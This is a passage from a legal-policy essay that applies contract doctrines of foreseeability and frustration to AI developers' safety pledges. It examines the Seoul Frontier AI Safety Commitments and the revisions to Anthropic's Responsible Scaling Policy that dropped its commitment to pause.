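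The United States succeeded because the test was whether it had foreseen the scale of the change, and it would have lost if the test had been whether it had foreseen the kind of change. Using scale is easy to defend in this case because Article XIX is about quantities. A country that lowers a duty assumes something about how much imports will rise, and it matters little to the negotiators whether fashion or something else causes the rise.

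The working party gave the United States the benefit of the doubt on whether its producers had suffered serious injury, and found no conclusive evidence that it had broken the rules. But according to the WTO's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX*, the United States was to follow trends in consumption, production and imports, with the aim of restoring the concession on hat bodies once it could no longer justify a complete withdrawal. A developer whose claim rests on the scale of an event should accept a similar limit. If a sudden shortage of security engineers justified a delay, it should do so only while the shortage lasts.

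The United States was uneasy about the definition. In a 1951 paper, the State Department noted that American legislation no longer referred to unforeseen developments, and advised the US delegation to prevent or limit discussion of the point. Governments may well prefer to keep foresight vaguely defined when they might later need an excuse.

Applying the Hatters' Fur reasoning as a general rule would be dangerous. Most disasters are larger or faster versions of something familiar, so a promisor would nearly always have an excuse if it could cite the disaster's scale.

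### One pandemic, several descriptions

Courts in many places have had to describe the same event, the COVID-19 pandemic. Best Lawyers, a legal publisher, presents arguments on both sides of whether it was foreseeable. The earlier, comparatively mild Ebola outbreak suggests that a pandemic was foreseeable. But the closest parallel to COVID-19's severity was the influenza of a century earlier, and even people who expected the virus might not have predicted how governments would respond. Schwartz argues in *Frustration, the MAC Clause, and COVID-19* that the pandemic was precisely the type of event that the doctrine of frustration exists to address.

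In New York, how the event is described can decide a case. The Second Circuit restated the state's law in *In re NTS W. USA Corp* (2022), saying that a party cannot claim frustration if the event was foreseeable and the parties could have provided for it.

In *A/R Retail LLC v Hugo Boss Retail, Inc*, a landlord sued for millions of dollars in unpaid rent on a shop in Manhattan. The tenant based its defense partly on government orders that had closed the shop and then restricted customers' access. The court held that the risk of such orders was foreseeable because the lease addressed it in the force majeure clause, which covers events outside the parties' control. It was enough that the parties had foreseen this kind of event, even if they had not imagined orders on such a scale.

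A federal judge in New York took a different approach to a dispute between Banco Santander's Brazilian business and American Airlines, described in *Current Trends in Force Majeure Clauses in the Wake of COVID-19* (Corbalis, 2021). The bank had agreed to buy a minimum number of air miles each year for a joint credit card. After American suspended its flights between Brazil and the United States, the bank argued that the suspension and a collapse in demand for air travel had made the contract worthless to it. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, an early ruling that decided only that the claim could continue. She reasoned that even if the parties had foreseen the suspension, the bank also relied on other events that it said were unprecedented, so she was willing to consider the combination.

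In *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd & Ors v Cine-UK Ltd* (2021), an English High Court case, the tenants of a cinema, a bingo hall and a shop had stopped paying rent. The judge, Master Dagnall, said that after the SARS outbreak people could have foreseen the Covid-19 pandemic and the resulting regulations, but that these were still properly called "unprecedented". He was prepared to accept that they might in principle be serious enough to end a contract. The tenants lost because he expected the closures to last no more than 18 months, after which the cinema and the bingo hall would still have more than ten years left on their leases, and the shop more than one.

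The judgment also shows why dates matter. The cinema's lease dated from January 2002, and the other two from March 2008 and September 2017. SARS emerged in November 2002, so nobody who signed the cinema's lease could have known about it. Dagnall did say elsewhere that the possibility of pandemics was common knowledge when all three leases began. The closures were also too short for the difference in dates to affect the result, though it might have in a closer case.

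Some tenants did better. In March 2021 a trial judge in Brooklyn excused a tenant and its guarantor from paying rent for a period of forced closure, because performance had been objectively impossible, according to Holland & Knight's *March Decisions Bring Mixed Results for Parties* (2021). Two weeks earlier another New York judge had held a guarantor liable for rent. The New York Appellate Division later said in *Fives 160th, LLC v. Qing Zhao* that it had already decided that the pandemic could not excuse lease obligations on grounds of frustration or impossibility. It added that the tenants in that case had never been prevented from operating their restaurant.

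These courts knew the same facts about the virus, but they differed partly because the contracts depended on different things. The Hugo Boss lease had a term about government orders, so the judge had reason to ask about that kind of event. The bank's contract made commercial sense only if enough people wanted to fly, and several events together had destroyed that demand.

### Choosing the level

Almost any event can count as foreseen or unforeseen, depending on how broadly one describes it, and lawyers choose the description that suits their client. According to Farrell Fritz's *The Secret's Out*, the landlord in a dispute over a Victoria's Secret shop argued that the lease had contemplated the precise risk and put it on the tenant. The tenant replied that the lease contemplated only a "temporary store closure", not a government shutdown of all non-essential business in New York City.

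The judge therefore needs a reason for the choice that does not depend on the result. A good test is to ask which fact would have led the developer to write a different pledge, had it known that fact at the time. The answer has to come from the evidence of that date:

- A pledge depends on the *kind* of event if the duty arises whenever the event happens, with no date, quantity or further condition. Most halt clauses are like this.
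- It depends on *scale* if the developer stated or clearly assumed a quantity, such as a budget, a deadline or a maximum length for a pause.
- It depends on a *combination* if the developer tied its duty to something else, for example by promising to halt for as long as a named group of rivals did the same.

A developer can foresee a risk without foreseeing details that affect neither the duty nor the reasons for it. It may not have known which rival would overtake it, or in which month, but it would have written the same pledge if it had.

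Whether a developer foresaw a risk can depend on how specifically the risk is described. Suppose a developer publishes a halt clause for biological weapons in 2023 and writes that some competitors may never match its safeguards. In 2026 one of its models crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. In the same quarter, three rivals release equally capable models without safeguards, and the government closes the agency that was expected to restrain them.

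| Level | Description of the event | What the developer foresaw in 2023 | Result if the pledge depended on this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Rivals release models without matching safeguards | It wrote that this might happen | The developer is bound |
| Scale | Three rivals do so within three months | It expected fewer, over a longer period | The developer has an arguable claim |
| Combination | They do so just as the government closes its AI agency | Nothing suggests that it considered this | Foresight does not defeat the claim |

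The clause does not mention the number of rivals or the agency, so the outcome depends on the kind of event, and the developer is bound. The outcome could be different if the developer had promised to halt only while the agency was regulating all its competitors. Even then, before releasing the developer, the judge would have to ask whether it had accepted the risk in some other way or had helped to cause the event.

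If the evidence does not show in how much detail the developer foresaw the risk, the judge should ask whether it foresaw that kind of event, because the developer wrote the pledge alone and could have added a number or a condition. An extreme difference in scale might still justify an exception, as in Lord Justice Rix's example of a strike that lasts so long that the contract becomes a different one.

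### Forecasts of the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts can help separate what people foresaw about an event from what surprised them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included "superforecasters" (people with proven records in forecasting) and experts in subjects such as AI.

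One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent, and the domain experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests of AI. Across all four, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

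The participants foresaw the kind of event, since the tournament asked them when AI would win a gold medal, but most did not foresee the timing. The experts' figure of 8.6 per cent is about one chance in twelve, and most warehouse owners would insure against a fire that likely. *Chitty*'s test for merely foreseeable events is whether the parties could reasonably be thought to have foreseen one "as a real possibility". On that test, a court might well count the experts' figure as foresight of the timing too. The superforecasters' figure, about one chance in 43, is harder to classify. The law sets no percentage, but it seems reasonable to require a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, because a careful person prepares for even a small chance of catastrophe.

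What follows for a developer depends on how it wrote its pledge. Suppose that in October 2022 it had used gold-medal performance as a stand-in for some dangerous ability, and had chosen one of these wordings:

- *"We will halt work on any model that reaches this level until our safeguards are ready."* The duty depends on the capability, whenever it arrives. The developer may have expected ten years to prepare and had fewer than three, but it promised to wait for the safeguards and is bound.
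- *"We will not release a model at this level before 2030."* The developer may have picked 2030 because it expected the capability to arrive at about that time, which would have made the wait short. The wait is now four and a half years. If its statements in 2022 confirm that assumption, the pledge depended on scale, and the developer can argue that it did not foresee so long a delay. It would still have to answer the experts' one chance in twelve.
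- *"Our safeguards for models at this level will be ready by the end of 2030."* Here the surprise hurts the public. A model could exist for more than five years without the safeguards, and the developer would not be in breach. Release can only remove a duty, so the law on changed circumstances does not help anyone who wants the safeguards sooner.

A capability threshold leaves less room for argument about timing than a date does, and it protects the public if progress is faster than expected.

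A developer's claim that the speed of AI progress surprised it also becomes less convincing as such surprises recur. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts with progress between 2021 and 2023. Progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, exceeded almost everything the forecasters had thought likely. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that AI crossed an important threshold for biological risk in early 2025, although most of the experts it surveyed had not expected this until 2030.

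More recent forecasts have been better. The Epoch AI post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most tests. The exception was a cybersecurity test on which forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points, partly because some had not extended the existing trend. A developer that makes a pledge in 2026 knows about these errors, so it would be unreasonable to assume that a dangerous capability will arrive no earlier than the typical forecast.

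A simple check is whether the event continued a trend already visible on the date of the pledge. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The check therefore works better for steady progress on a test than for a sudden change in government policy.

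### The Seoul commitments

The same steps apply to a joint pledge. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA (2024), a database of AI governance documents, reproduces the text. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. It also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

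The original signatories made the pledge on 21 May 2024. The UK government added more organisations to the list in February 2025, so a judge would have to find out when each of these agreed. Later signatories may have had better information, such as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which was available from January 2025 and noted that AI capabilities had increased further since late 2023.

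There is plenty of evidence about what the original signatories could foresee. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which governments received at the summit, recorded that experts disagreed about future capabilities and risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed that week to work on thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons.

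Suppose a signatory crosses its threshold, cannot reduce the risk, and asks to be released from its commitment to halt because its rivals are carrying on. The signatories clearly contemplated the general kind of risk, a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, because the halt is meant for that case. Surprise at the speed of progress would not justify the request either, because the commitment has no date and experts' disagreement about that speed was public. The commitments do not mention competition, but every signatory knew that it had rivals, including some that had not signed.

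The developer's best argument would concern a combination of events, such as most other signatories abandoning the commitments within a few weeks, and it could point out that the companies made the pledge together. But the text applies the halt to each organisation's own models and does not make it conditional on what the others do. The pledge therefore depends on the kind of event, and the developer should still halt.

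A developer might have more success claiming a right to amend its pledge. The companies said that their "approaches" to meeting the three agreed outcomes might evolve with the science, and promised to publish their reasons for any change. This could mean that they may change the methods while keeping the outcomes. But the halt appears in one of the paragraphs describing the approaches, so a developer could argue that the halt itself may change. That reading seems too generous if the developer's reason is commercial and it has learned only that its rivals are ahead, because the companies gave evolving science as the ground for change. In any case, the developer should make the change before a model crosses the threshold.

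### The cost of candour

A rule based on what a developer actually foresaw penalises candour, so a lawyer might advise the developer to list fewer risks. The public and regulators would then learn less about dangers that the developer understands better than they do.

An objective test removes much of this incentive. The judge would treat the developer as having foreseen whatever any competent developer would have foreseen on the date of the pledge. A company that left competition out of its framework would gain nothing, because every competent developer knows about competition. The judge could look at other companies' frameworks, official reports and published forecasts, none of which the developer can change by keeping quiet. The GATT working party used this kind of test when it asked what negotiators "could and should have foreseen".

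The judge should also count anything the developer actually foresaw. In 2022, a company with a strong unreleased mathematics model might have known that the public forecasts were too low, and it should not be able to use other people's ignorance as an excuse. This rule slightly penalises candour, since a developer that publishes a warning nobody else has thought of may lose an excuse. But under the heavy burden borrowed from *Rufo*, the developer could use the warning as evidence of its good faith.

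A drawback of the objective test is that it treats developers as having foreseen risks they honestly missed. This is particularly hard on a small company, which may have nobody whose job is to study forecasts or rival frameworks. A lower standard for small companies would be easier on them, but it would also make their pledges less reliable, and a small company can still build a dangerous model.

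Hindsight also makes it hard to judge what a developer foresaw. Someone who has watched AI win gold medals may struggle to believe that a competent person in 2022 thought this unlikely. Forecasts recorded at the time help somewhat, but competent people can disagree. The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a judge's decision might depend on which group set the standard.

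The test could also discourage developers from making pledges. If courts or critics will treat almost every future event as foreseeable, developers are safest promising very little. Laws that require a safety framework reduce this problem, but they let developers decide much of the framework's content.

These drawbacks are smallest when the objective test concerns the kind of event. Competent developers can be expected to know that rivals may be careless, safeguards may be late and governments may not act. They disagree much more about how quickly such things will happen and which will happen together. The objective test should therefore apply to the kind of event, while the scale of events and how they combine should count against a developer only if the evidence shows that it actually had them in mind.

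## Case one: Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, explaining that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Less than nine months later it announced that it had met a threshold much like one that would have required those safeguards under the old policy. Anthropic has written enough about what it expected for an outsider to check each explanation against the documents.

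### The terms in September 2023

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2, set out ASL-3 in detail, and left ASL-4 and above for later. On the second page, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling" of new models, hold back their release, or do both, if its ability to scale ever "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the level in question. Scaling meant making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms.

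Anthropic clearly meant to stop training if necessary. If a test suggested that a model was nearing the next level and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the test was sound, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause.

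Updates to the policy required the board's approval. Anthropic expected "most updates to this process to be incremental", such as a new level or a revised set of tests. But in an extreme emergency, it wrote, "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response". Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

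This exception would rarely apply, because an ordinary competitor is not a rogue state, but it shows that Anthropic was thinking about reckless rivals when it made the pledge. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that a model's level might fall if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were dangerous too. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". So in 2023 Anthropic considered and rejected an argument close to the one it later made for version 3.0.

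### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic keeps a public list of the policy's versions and changes. The most important for the pledge are these:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Makes the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the duty to pause; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and a footnote on rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
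| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the unilateral duty to pause with plans, public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews |
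| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; limits which staff must see unredacted risk reports |

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the footnote on rivals, which applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government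 for regulation.

This was an escape clause, wider than the emergency exception because the rival did not have to be a rogue state. But it still depended on what a rival had done or was about to do. Anthropic could follow another developer across a threshold, but could not go first merely because it expected others to follow. The footnote also shows that by October 2024 Anthropic had considered uncooperative rivals and decided how far their conduct would excuse it from its commitment.

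In March 2025, version 2.1 removed a different kind of promise, Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and likewise for each higher level. Anthropic dropped it because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reason is sensible, and the same version added two thresholds that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. But the ASL-4 safeguards were still largely undefined in February 2026, when Anthropic cited the difficulty of the higher levels as a reason for starting again.

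The insider change of May 2025 was smaller, and came eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 had required ASL-3 security to stop attackers among the company's own employees, and the change excluded sophisticated insiders from that requirement. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they were more likely to get one by defeating the safeguards than by stealing the model. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic reasoned that they made little difference to the risk.

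That may well be right. But Anthropic did not point to anything it had learned since October 2024, when it considered employees and put them on the list, so a claim of release would have failed. The change was valid as an amendment because it came before the duty fell due, and it kept most of the protection against theft. It would look better if the company had made it six months earlier.

### Testing the three explanations

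Anthropic's foresight should be judged as of May 2025, when it last reissued the old pledge. By then it had twenty months' experience of the policy and knew much more than at the start.

The easiest explanation to test is that the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic reported that it had supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped with biology, and that the results were still unclear. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic could still decide what to do about its own models, since it applied the safeguards as a precaution. But its own uncertainty gave it a weak public case for other companies and governments to act.

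Anthropic had foreseen that it might be unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. In 2023 it warned of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of its tests for misuse. A footnote in versions 2.0 and 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a "substantial period" in which models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk. In that event it would apply the stricter safeguards, even though they might turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic may not have expected the uncertainty to last so long, but it set no time limit and did not make the pledge conditional on persuading anyone else.

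The political explanation is stronger, because Anthropic did not predict a turn against regulation anywhere in version 1.0. It wrote that version in the year the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from AI companies, and it mentioned emerging policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. Anthropic later wrote that by 2026 governments were putting competitiveness and growth first, and that discussions of safety had made little headway at the federal level. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, seems to have been honestly surprised, saying, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

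By May 2025, however, this was no longer a surprise. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety four months earlier, and Anthropic renewed its pledge twice after that. Anthropic also now says it "hoped" that governments would see the danger by the time it reached the higher levels, and would help, but the pledge did not make their help a condition. Similarly, the man who hired a cab to see the Derby hoped there would be a race, but he owed the fare even without one. Some of the help did arrive, since Anthropic counts the new laws in California, New York and the EU among the policy's successes.

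Some critics partly blame Anthropic for the lack of political support for a pause. I.M.J. McInnis, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that developers are responsible for building political will, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had instead disparaged the idea of a pause. A developer that cites a lack of support for pausing should be able to show that it asked for that support, even if one company has little influence over a national government's attitude.

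The explanation about safeguards is the weakest. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it recalled recognising that at some later thresholds the necessary measures "would likely be difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally", such as making models highly robust against misuse by states. A judge would find this very clear evidence that the promisor had contemplated the risk. It is consistent with the 2023 text, in which Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would need new security research and several years of planning.

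The company might answer by citing versions 2.0 and 2.2, which called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". If it believed that in May 2025, it could say their difficulty came as a surprise, but then its account of having expected the difficulty all along would be wrong. Perhaps it meant that the safeguards were achievable with government help, though a reader of version 2.2 would not have guessed that.

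Anthropic also cited a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND published the report in 2024, and Anthropic listed it as guidance in version 2.0, so the company had access to the finding when it renewed the pledge. Version 3.0 recommends that the industry meet only about the fourth level at the AI research threshold, so the fact that the fifth is not currently possible does not by itself explain why Anthropic had to drop the duty.

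Anthropic promised to wait until it had a defence against every foreign intelligence service, a promise it could make without being sure it could invent one.

Anthropic's best argument is that the three problems arrived together: it could not build the safeguards alone, governments would not help, and the evidence was too unclear to change their minds. Perhaps nobody at the company foresaw that combination in 2023, though all three problems were visible at once by May 2025. But the combination matters only if the pledge depended on it, and the pledge required a pause whenever scaling outran the safeguards, whatever the reason.

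### Rivals and the escape clauses that Karnofsky proposed

A worry about competitors underlies these explanations. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It said that if a careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

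Holden Karnofsky was thinking about this problem before Anthropic published its policy. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. METR's introduction to the idea discussed the danger that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and suggested that policies should allow for it. Karnofsky repeated the advice in a 2024 report on if-then commitments, proposing that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause. Under this clause, a developer might stop complying if someone who was not complying came close to building more capable models.

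Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and became a leading advocate of version 3.0. He can fairly say that he never thought a company should pause regardless of what its rivals did. His proposal is a weaker defense for Anthropic, because it shows that people close to the project had foreseen uncooperative rivals and knew how to write a clause about them. Anthropic's own clause, a footnote in version 2.0, was narrower. It required a rival to endanger the world by crossing a threshold without safeguards, while Karnofsky's would have required only that the rival be nearly ahead.

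Anthropic describes the old policy as a promise to keep risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description is slightly too strong, given the footnote, but it makes it very hard to argue that the pledge had always depended on other companies making the same one.

### A change made before the trigger

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the race it feared looked likely enough to prepare for, but that "this situation has not yet arisen". No careful developer had paused and been overtaken by the others, and Anthropic had not found that any of its models had reached the higher thresholds.

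This weakens a claim to be released from the commitment, because release depends on something that has already happened, and a forecast that keeping the promise will one day do harm does not meet that condition. Hungary made a similar mistake when it ended the Danube treaty before Czechoslovakia had diverted the river.

If the change was an amendment, it also helps that Anthropic rewrote its duties before they fell due, published its reasons and did not try to excuse an earlier failure. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the company broke its promises, thanked it for announcing the change in advance. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke an escape clause, but decided against it, partly because staff needed to know which safety work to do in the meantime. He thought the old targets were pushing them towards unachievable goals and distorting their assessments of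 risk.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic would have made the same change if the trigger had been two years away. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. They could therefore foresee that the duty might apply. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, nearly two years before the company announced that it had met the AI research threshold. This suggests that the change was not a last-minute attempt to avoid the duty.

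For thirteen months Anthropic's staff discussed replacing the pledge while the company kept it in force and reissued it twice. Someone who took a job there in the summer of 2025 because of the commitment to pause could not have known about these discussions. Anthropic gave the public no advance notice, because version 3.0 took effect on the day it was announced. A few months' warning would have done Anthropic little harm, since by its own account no model had yet reached the higher levels.

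### What people were entitled to expect

The loudest dispute about version 3.0 is over what Anthropic had originally promised. The company says it always intended the policy to be a living document. It said in the opening paragraph of version 1.0 that the framework would "evolve over time", and it set out how the board would approve changes.

Karnofsky, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, added that a voluntary pause had never been a core aim of such policies. He had wanted them to make companies work harder on safety, give governments tested practices to turn into law, and build agreement about the risks. None of this required a firm promise to stop. He expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, as other projects of his had. He wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and thought it better to correct that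 impression than to preserve it.

He also defended the change on its merits, arguing that a rigid commitment is dangerous when nobody knows enough to write a good one, because it may force a company into a burdensome step that does little for safety. He feared that the old policy might have required Anthropic to pause for years to achieve security against states, while competitors not far behind treated the pause as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

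Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit that supports the AI safety community, remembers the promise differently. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, an allusion to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Habryka, some also said they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. If he is right, they were promising to pause in the same situation that Anthropic later gave as its reason for dropping the promise.

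When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, quoted the sentence from the second page and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy". He has since said that he was explaining the policy's limits, not claiming that they would never change. His reply can be read that way, but he had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, which suggests that he took them seriously.

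Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, accused Anthropic of using the apparent firmness of the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted stricter rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played a part in recruitment, and said that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were. He called this "pretty poor judgement". He disagreed about regulation, saying the early commitments were meant to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

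Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that dropping it was right. He does not think the company should have paused merely because it had said it would, but he thinks people who break promises should still answer for it. Karnofsky replied to complaints of this kind that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or who had made an important decision because of a promise. It is reasonable to ask for such examples, and claims about private conversations are hard to check.

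Anthropic's public documents are strong evidence of what it intended by its commitment to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company said that it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect". A reader of this official statement would not have supposed that the pause depended on rivals or regulators. Karnofsky understood the commitment differently, but he did not work at Anthropic when it made the pledge, so his intentions are weak evidence of the company's.

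Anthropic had reserved a power to amend, as it says, and Thomas is right that the early versions never explained what a "commitment" was. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. On the fairest reading, the company made a firm but revisable promise, told readers to expect mostly small revisions, and then made a very large one.

### The AI research threshold

The old pledge would soon have faced a serious test. In version 2.2, Anthropic set two thresholds for models that speed up AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold,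 but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which models improve. A model that reached it would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect it from theft by states, and Anthropic expected it might need more. A government that stole such a model could use it to build stronger ones.

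Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold, which Anthropic has since revised twice. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company would meet the threshold if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seemed likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models had been growing ninefold a year in effective scale, they would have to grow about 81-fold in a year. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

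Anthropic explained in the changelog that it intended the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The company compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The first baseline is hypothetical, so the comparison depends heavily on the company's judgement. Anthropic must discuss in its risk reports whether it has crossed the threshold, though it may redact parts of the public versions.

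In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The policy requires only an expectation that progress will double, so Anthropic did not have to wait until it had. Anthropic deserves some credit for that wording, since it could have required proof.

What followed from the finding was mostly a duty to explain. Under version 3.4 Anthropic plans, at this threshold, to do the following:

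- pursue ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble;
- test its models systematically for harmful tendencies;
- improve its own attempts to defeat its safeguards until they outperform those of outside participants in its bug bounty programmes;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one independent expert to review them.

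The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who see a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment in public. When the review becomes compulsory is somewhat open to argument. It is required for a heavily redacted report on a model that has itself crossed the threshold, but the company can find that the threshold has been met based on progress it expects. It would be odd for the company to make that finding early and then postpone the review that comes with it.

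Version 3.4 requires a pause only in certain cases that depend on competitors, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one in others. Version 2.2 would have required ASL-4 security for any model that reached AI R&D-5. If Anthropic's finding in November 2026 rested on what it expected, the company could have gained a little time by arguing that no existing model had reached that level. It would then have had to halt, unless it had solved a problem that it said in February might have no solution.

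### A verdict under each strength of the rule

Anthropic amended its commitment to pause rather than claiming to be released from it. It had announced its power to amend from the beginning and used it before it was required to pause, so it did not breach the commitment. But suppose it had left version 2.2 in place, trained a model that crossed the AI R&D-5 threshold, and then asked to be released for the reasons it gave in February 2026.

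Under a complete bar, the request fails. Anthropic wrote about unclear tests and reckless rivals before it last renewed the pledge, and it says it had expected to be unable to meet the later safeguards. Only the change in political climate is arguable as a ground, and only if the bar is limited to what the company actually foresaw. Even then, the change would have to undermine an essential basis of the pledge, and the text does not indicate that federal regulation was one.

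If foresight creates a presumption, Anthropic could try to rebut it with evidence that it never meant to bear the risk of competition alone. The footnote in version 2.0 is good evidence of this where a rival has crossed a threshold, or is about to, without safeguards. But Anthropic would not need release in that case, because it could use the escape clause. In less serious cases, the 2023 footnote and the statement to the British government suggest that Anthropic did mean to bear the risk, so the presumption stands.

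Whether Anthropic meets the heavy burden is a closer question. There is no strong evidence of bad faith, and Anthropic can show real effort. It built the ASL-3 safeguards, at what it called reasonable cost, and developed better filters to comply with its own policy. It has less to show on ASL-4 and would have to explain why it had not defined those safeguards sooner. It would fail, however, because the change was too broad. If the obstacle was security against states, Anthropic could have asked to replace that requirement with the best security available and kept the duty to pause over other dangers, such as a model with harmful goals. Version 3.0 removed the unilateral duty for every danger. The change also had no approval from an independent judge, since Anthropic's own board made the decision in consultation with the Trust.

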